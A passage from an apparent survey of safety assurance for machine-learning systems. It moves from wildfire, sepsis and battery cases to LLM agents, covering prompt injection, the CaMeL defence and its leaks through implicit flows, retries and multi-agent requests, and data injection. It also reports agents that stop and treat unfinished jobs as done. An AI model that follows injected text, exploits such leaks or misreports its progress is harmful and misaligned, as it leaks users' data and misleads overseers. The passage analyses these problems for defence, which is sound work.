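The network made 921 detections in all, so it met the 95% requirement on any reading. Whether it met the limit on false alarms depends on who judges the pixels. The critical reading counts 96 false alarms, nearly twice the limit of 52, though Hawkins and colleagues say it "marginally missed" the limit. The 96 came from a selection of satellite passes, so they don't show how many false alarms there would be in a month.

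The paper appeared before the satellites had flown, and its deployment argument ends with these tests. It describes no erroneous behaviour log, onboard monitor or automatic response to errors. The firefighters can partly compensate by checking alerts against reports from the ground, but they cannot do this when the satellite misses a fire.

### Treatment advice for sepsis

The AI Clinician advises doctors on doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It learned from the records of past intensive-care patients. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines four hazardous kinds of treatment decision and compares how often the system recommended them with how often the patients' doctors made them. Three of the four were less common in the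 system's recommendations than in the doctors' decisions, and the difference in the fourth was not statistically significant. The researchers then changed the reward used in training to penalise hazardous choices, and the retrained system was safer than the original.

This reduces errors at the source instead of containing them. The doctor has to notice and respond to the errors that remain. Past records cannot show how often a busy doctor would notice a bad recommendation, because none of the doctors in those records had received one. The comparison may also be unfair to the doctors, who could have had good reasons for their decisions that the data does not contain.

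### A battery estimator with faulty sensor readings

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) assesses a neural network that estimates how full a car's battery is from the battery's voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can then overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. The paper is an assessment study rather than a full safety case, but it is the only one of the four whose tests deliberately corrupt the component's inputs.

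Their design adds a simple non-ML monitor that reads the voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate. This lets them assess the monitor under ISO 26262, like any other software, and the network under ISO/PAS 8800. They warn that the network keeps some of the safety requirements unless the monitor can intervene in every type of network failure.

Skoglund and colleagues tested the network by imitating a common hardware fault. A computer stores each reading as 64 bits, and they forced one bit at a time to stay at 0 or 1 while the battery ran down. They did this for 62 bits in each of the three inputs, leaving out the first two bits because changing them might crash the program. They compared the resulting estimates with those from undisturbed readings.

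Voltage faults caused the largest errors in the estimates, followed by current faults and then temperature faults. Larger disturbances did not reliably cause larger errors. Forcing digits to 0 distorted the temperature readings more than the voltage or current readings, but the distorted temperature readings changed the estimates least. The effect of a fault also depended on the state of the battery. One voltage fault had almost no effect until the charge fell below about 44%, so engineers who tested only with a full battery would have missed it.

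These results suggest that the monitor needs more than a range check. The software scales every reading to lie between 0 and 1. If the digit behind that voltage fault sticks at 1, a reading of 0.4 becomes 1.6, which a range check would catch. If the same digit sticks at 0, a reading of 0.8 becomes 0.2, an ordinary value that the check would miss. The monitor would have to detect that the voltage had changed implausibly fast or no longer fitted the current. It would also need a voltage sensor that it does not share with the network.

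Skoglund and colleagues leave it to future work to test the monitor and decide what the car should do without an estimate. Their data covers only discharging batteries, although the worst hazard arises during charging. They consider the results illustrative for charging too. That is plausible for the network's sensitivity to faults, but the results are little guide to how far off the estimates would be during charging.

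### Predicted errors and service experience

On the points that matter for the AMLAS argument, the four cases compare as follows:

| | SMIRK | Wildfire alerts | AI Clinician | Battery estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors listed | Three weaknesses in a log | Missed, false and misplaced fires, but no log | Four hazardous kinds of decision | Standard sensor failures, such as stuck or out-of-range signals |
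| Monitor | Autoencoder and rules, only after a detection | None on board | The doctor | A simple check, not yet tested |
| Response | Leave braking to the driver | Firefighters consult other sources | The doctor overrules the advice | Block the estimate |
| System-level test | 76 simulated drives | Real images on simulated satellite hardware | None, only past patient records | None, only faults in the network's inputs |
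| Left undeveloped | Responses to missed pedestrians | Log, monitoring and response | How often doctors catch bad advice | Fallback after the estimate is blocked |

The cases show that engineers can write out the full argument and that outsiders can then check it. Outsiders can find both the conflict between SMIRK's two limits and the trouble with the construction worker by comparing numbers that Borg and colleagues published. Readers could have found neither if a company had released only a statement of compliance.

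None of the four compares its list of errors with errors that occurred in service. SMIRK cannot, because its developers say nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. The others relied on stored images, old patient records and laboratory measurements. The prostate cancer tool comes closer, because Jia and colleagues examined errors from its real use. For the rest, nobody has used evidence from outside the project to test the premise that the engineers have identified enough of the possible errors (J6.2).

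Engineers could run a weaker test without deployment by freezing the log before independent verification begins, then counting how many of the errors found in verification were already in it. For the wildfire developers, the false detections in cities would have counted as a success if they had logged their worry about the labels. The misplaced fire would have counted against them. SMIRK's team would have learned whether anyone had expected the autoencoder to reject a road worker. None of the four reports such a count.

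The wildfire project is the easiest to test in practice. Hawkins and colleagues plan to compare alerts with other fire data from the ground once the satellites are operating. In tests, the network missed 0.76% of fires by their strictest count. Suppose that other sources confirm 1,000 visible fires in the first season and the satellites missed 30 of them. The system would comfortably meet the requirement to find 95% of fires, but its miss rate would be about four times the rate in the tests, and the engineers should find out what those 30 fires have in common.

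## Language models that act through tools

SMIRK outputs a decision to brake, and the battery estimator outputs a number. A language model can output any text, including a command to send an email or move money. Paterson and colleagues note that their version of AMLAS mainly covers traditional ML components, such as image classifiers, rather than generative models, such as large language models. Engineers who want to apply the safety argument to a language model first have to work out what the argument's terms mean for that kind of model.

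An *agent* is a program that connects a language model to *tools*, which are functions such as "list my calendar events" or "send an email". The program passes a user's request to the model, which outputs either an answer or a tool call. If the output is a tool call, the program runs it, adds the result to the model's input text, and runs the model again. This repeats until the model outputs an answer. The model is the machine learning component, and the system is the agent together with its tools and the accounts they control.

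### Erroneous documents and erroneous actions

The model's inputs are the user's request, documents and tool results. Some errors in them are familiar, such as last year's prices returned by a search tool. A newer kind is *prompt injection*, text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker usually hides it in material the agent will read for another task, such as a web page the user wants summarised. The model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so it may follow a sentence it was only supposed to summarise. The sentence can be ordinary English, so a check for unfamiliar inputs may not flag it.

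An erroneous output can be a tool call that is wrong (deleting the wrong event), unauthorised (publishing a private file) or mistimed (paying an invoice a second time). It can also be a missing call, or a final answer given before the job is done.

Engineers could classify the pedestrian detector's errors exhaustively because its output for each frame was a list of boxes. The same approach only partly works for an agent. An agent with three tools can make only three kinds of call, and engineers can write down the worst that each could do. But if one of the tools sends emails, "sent an email" covers both a polite note and the disclosure of someone's medical history. Harm may also come from a combination of calls, and three tools allow 59,049 sequences of ten calls, ignoring what each call contains. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a program of the same name that enforces permissions on agents,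 acknowledges that such a program can reject unknown tools but cannot fully infer the consequences of using every permitted one.

Language models also differ from the detector in that their errors may not repeat. Agents usually pick each reply at random from those to which the model assigns a high probability, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. Khlaaf's description of ML models as non-deterministic fits these systems much better than it fits a fixed detector.

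### From a leaked appointment to an enforced rule

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) use STPA, the control-based hazard analysis, to derive rules for an agent's tool calls. They choose an agent with one narrow task because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that can do anything. The agent resolves calendar clashes with three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email.

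In one example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at noon, when she already has a meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 pm, and she agrees. It then emails her colleagues to explain the change and mentions the appointment. No attacker is involved, and each tool works as designed.

Doshi and colleagues get from this hazard to a rule in four steps:

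1. *Losses.* They list the people affected, what each values and how each could lose it. The user values privacy, so one loss is the leak of private information. Other attendees value timely notice, so another is a late update.
2. *Hazardous behaviour.* They ask what the agent could do to cause each loss. It could put private information in an email.
3. *Requirements.* Emails must contain only essential details of the event, with no private information unless the user has authorised it. The agent must also promptly notify all other attendees of any change.
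4. *Specifications.* They turn the requirements into rules that software can check. Event details are private to the people attending, anything derived from private information is at least as private, and no email may contain information that is private from its recipient. A second rule is that one email to each attendee must directly follow every change to an event.

The rule about private information is an example of *information flow control*, in which software labels data and restricts where it can go. When the agent lists the events, the appointment arrives with a label showing that only the user may see it. A checker outside the model intercepts the email to Bob and blocks it because its contents come from the appointment.

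It is hard to establish where the information in an email came from. Searching the email for the appointment's title is not enough, because the model might write "a clinic visit" instead of copying the title. A cautious checker would treat anything the model writes after reading the appointment as possibly revealing it. But it would then block every email to Bob, and the agent could not notify him of the change. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email.

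Even that does not fully satisfy the privacy rule. The agent chose 3 pm because of the appointment, so telling Bob the new time reveals that the user is busy at noon. The developers would have to decide that this is acceptable or have the agent ask the user.

To leave room for such decisions, Doshi and colleagues sort rules into four tiers:

| Tier | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | The checker always refuses | Private data may not go into an email |
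| Mustlist | The agent has to act | It emails each attendee after a change |
| Allowlist | The agent may act without asking | It sends the first such email |
| Confirmation | The user decides | The user wants to include a private detail |

The checker also needs correct labels. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard in which labels are optional and minimal. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring every tool to have labels for what it can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. If a label is "unsure", the agent asks the user. Someone still has to verify the labels on tools from unknown suppliers.

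So far, Doshi and colleagues have tested the rules only in a formal model. They described the agent in Alloy, a logical modelling language, whose analyser searched every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found sequences that leaked private data, but it found none once the rules were added. The agent could still reschedule an event and notify the attendees. This is good evidence that the rules can work together, but the researchers had not yet built the checker for a running agent.

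### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is a working design for defending against prompt injection. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's proposal to divide the work between two models. A *privileged* model reads the user's request and decides which tools to call, but never receives untrusted data. A *quarantined* model, which cannot call tools, reads that data.

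In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short Python program. If the user asks the agent to send Bob a summary of some meeting notes, the plan might be:

```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this text", notes)
send_email("bob@example.com", summary)
```

If an attacker adds a line to the notes telling the agent to email them to a stranger, the quarantined model may write a bad summary as a result. It cannot add a second email, because the plan was complete before any model processed the notes. Security engineers call this property *control-flow integrity*.

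Injected text can still corrupt the data a plan uses. If the plan took Bob's address from the notes, the attacker could change it. CaMeL therefore also records where each value came from and checks that origin against security policies before each tool call. One policy might block sending private notes to an address that came from an untrusted file.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured the cost of these policies on simulated banking tasks. They ran 16 tasks three times each, with and without attacks:

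| CaMeL's policies | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 378 of 382 |
| On | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |
| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 357 of 357 |

The policies stopped the last few attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. The percentages are uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks, and the attack figures include only runs that finished. Garby and colleagues also point out that in about two-thirds of the task and attack combinations, the attack needs a tool that the plan would never use. Planning before reading generally defeats these attacks without any policy.

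That protection can also reduce how many tasks agents complete. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents on industrial maintenance tasks, with all policies off. CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected result can make another call, but CaMeL can only follow branches that the privileged model included in the plan. In some runs, one agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, which later steps used as if they were correct.

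No attacker causes these erroneous inputs, and CaMeL may handle them worse than an ordinary agent would. An engineer who adds CaMeL to eliminate one erroneous behaviour should expect to record new ones in the erroneous behaviour log.

### Where the protection leaks

CaMeL's guarantee covers only the information that its software tracks. Garby and colleagues found a gap in the tracking that lets a program reveal a secret by skipping a step. Suppose a program changes a variable only if the bank balance is low, then sends an email unless the variable has changed. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret. The program then sends the email, and its arrival reveals that the balance is high.

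They also found that CaMeL's retry loop runs outside the tracked program. Each refusal reveals a little about the secret data, and an attacker who can cause many retries can recover all of it. Even without an attacker, if a plan pays a bill and then fails at the next step, retrying may pay the bill again. Garby and colleagues' own agent avoids this by testing its plan on artificial data before it touches the real account. A machine-checked proof shows that information in the agent's software flows only where its labels allow, except where a plan explicitly overrides them.

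The guarantee also does not automatically extend from one agent to a team. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of agents that each used CaMeL. A coordinating agent collected job applicants' details from a database agent and put a summary of them in its request to a messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions. Text that an attacker had planted in the database could then make the messaging agent email the applicants' details to an outside address.

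Their remedy is to send instructions and data between agents separately, and to have software enforce the separation. On a benchmark with 949 attacked runs per model, the average share of successful attacks was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with the separation. On the maintenance tasks, the separation lowered the share of completed tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. The result against attacks is encouraging, but one of the models, GPT-5.5, also resisted every attack with no defence. The researchers warn that attackers who adapt to their target may succeed more often than the fixed attacks in the benchmark.

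Attackers can also supply false data instead of instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that such attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence, 23.1% with CaMeL's normal policies and never with its strictest ones. All of these results depend on an honest user. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that CaMeL trusts the user's request. If the user pastes an attacker's text into the request, the privileged model will read it.

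### An error log from real patients

Language models make errors even when nobody is trying to mislead them, and tests with planted attacks reveal little about those errors. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*. The model gpt-oss-120b reviewed the medical records of 277 patients in north-west England, and an experienced clinician judged its recommendations.

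The model flagged all 206 patients who needed a change to their treatment and wrongly flagged 12 of the 71 who did not. Its output was fully correct, including the recommended action, for only 130 of the 277 patients, so a test of detection alone would have greatly overstated its performance.

The researchers found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Failures | Example |
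|---|---|---|
| Acting despite uncertainty | 51 | Withholding methotrexate without asking the specialist who manages the condition |
| Applying guidelines without considering the patient | 49 | Restarting every heart drug that a frail 80-year-old had stopped nine months earlier |
| Misunderstanding how the NHS works | 30 | Treating two strengths of ramipril, which together make up the intended dose, as a mistake |
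| Wrong facts | 25 | Mistaking a heart drug for an opioid |
| Unsafe steps towards a sensible goal | 23 | Stopping a contraceptive before arranging another |

The clinician also rated the harm each failure could cause if someone followed the recommendation without checking it. About 48% of the failures would cause no harm, 44% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One failure, a recommendation to stop the heart drug verapamil immediately, could have caused severe harm. None seemed likely to cause death. These ratings may not apply to emergency medicine, where a wrong decision can do more damage.

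The list of causes is more useful to engineers than an error rate because different causes need different responses. Looking up drugs in an official database might prevent many of the 25 factual errors, but these are only 14% of the total. A rule against abruptly stopping drugs that need gradual withdrawal would address four failures. For many of the others, the records lacked information the model needed, such as what the patient wanted from treatment, so the model would have to recognise that the information was missing and ask for it.

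Better instructions may not be enough. The model's instructions explained that doctors often combine prescriptions to reach a dose, but it still objected to the two strengths of ramipril. The instructions also gave "Stop verapamil immediately" as an example of a well-written recommendation for a patient taking a drug that interacts with verapamil. That example may have contributed to the one potentially severe failure, though the researchers do not discuss this possibility. Doshi and colleagues have good reason to put their rules in a checker outside the model.

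A log of a model's errors is incomplete if it covers only one run per patient. When Normand and colleagues ran the model ten times on each patient, the results were highly consistent for only 14% of patients. When the model initially found no problem, a repeat run flagged one 37% of the time. Engineers need to run each case several times and record how often each error occurs.

The study tested recommendations rather than actions, because the model had no tools and reviewed each record in a single pass. With tools, it might have looked up missing information and avoided some failures. But if it could also change prescriptions, its mistakes would reach patients unless something stopped them.

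### Permitted actions that are wrong

A rule can block a forbidden action, but it cannot detect when a permitted action is wrong. A rule against stopping drugs would prevent the error with verapamil, but it would also make the reviewer useless, because stopping a drug is a normal result of a medication review.

Garby and colleagues found the same limit in their own agent, which resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and an attacker had replaced the bill with a false one. The agent read the file and used the payment tool, as the user had asked. A flow rule can stop this attack only by forbidding all payments based on files, which also blocks genuine bills. When the researchers removed the agent's ability to override its labels, the attack failed. But the share of tasks the agent completed when it was not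 under attack also fell, from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another.

This seems to defeat the monitoring premise, because no checker will recognise every bad decision. The usual reply is that the checker doesn't have to judge the decision if it can check the result. A program can compare a bill's account number with the supplier's number on file. After the calendar agent moves a meeting, a program can confirm that the meeting is still the same length, that it clashes with nothing, and that each attendee was sent exactly one email. As in the dependability perspective, the engineers trust a simple check more than the model.

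Checks like these are especially useful when an agent wrongly treats a job as finished. *DeployBench* (2026) tested whether agents could get published research software running, with a separate verification program for each of its 51 tasks. In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent stopped by itself before the software worked. The verification programs caught these failures, which an engineer relying on the agent's report could have missed. Such programs take a lot of work to create, however. For each task, the researchers first had to get the software running by hand.

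For some decisions, no such program is possible. Normand and colleagues tried to use past records to identify patients who needed a change of medication. Doctors had changed the medication of 30.8% of patients after reviews that recorded a problem, compared with 30.2% after reviews that recorded none. The researchers could not tell from the records who had needed a change, so they asked a clinician.

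Human review has weaknesses too. Doshi and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests for confirmation stop reading them carefully. Reviewers may also be biased towards the answer they are shown. In the medication study, the clinician saw the model's output before judging it, and for 96% of patients agreed with it about whether a change was needed. The researchers estimate that new runs of the same model would have matched the clinician's judgements for only about 88% of patients, and they attribute the difference to this bias.

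Automatic checks can leave reviewers with fewer decisions and more time for each. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 payments a month, of which 10 are wrong. A person who has to approve all 1,000 might catch five of the 10. Now suppose a program first approves 900 payments that match both an invoice and a known account, and one of those is wrong. The person then has more time for each of the other 100 and might catch eight of the nine wrong payments among them, so two wrong payments would go out instead of five.

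Engineers can also choose when someone reviews the agent's actions. A user can reschedule a meeting if the agent chose a bad time, so it may be enough to check the changes at the end of the day. It may be impossible to recover a payment or undo the effects of suddenly stopping a drug, so someone should approve these actions before the agent takes them.
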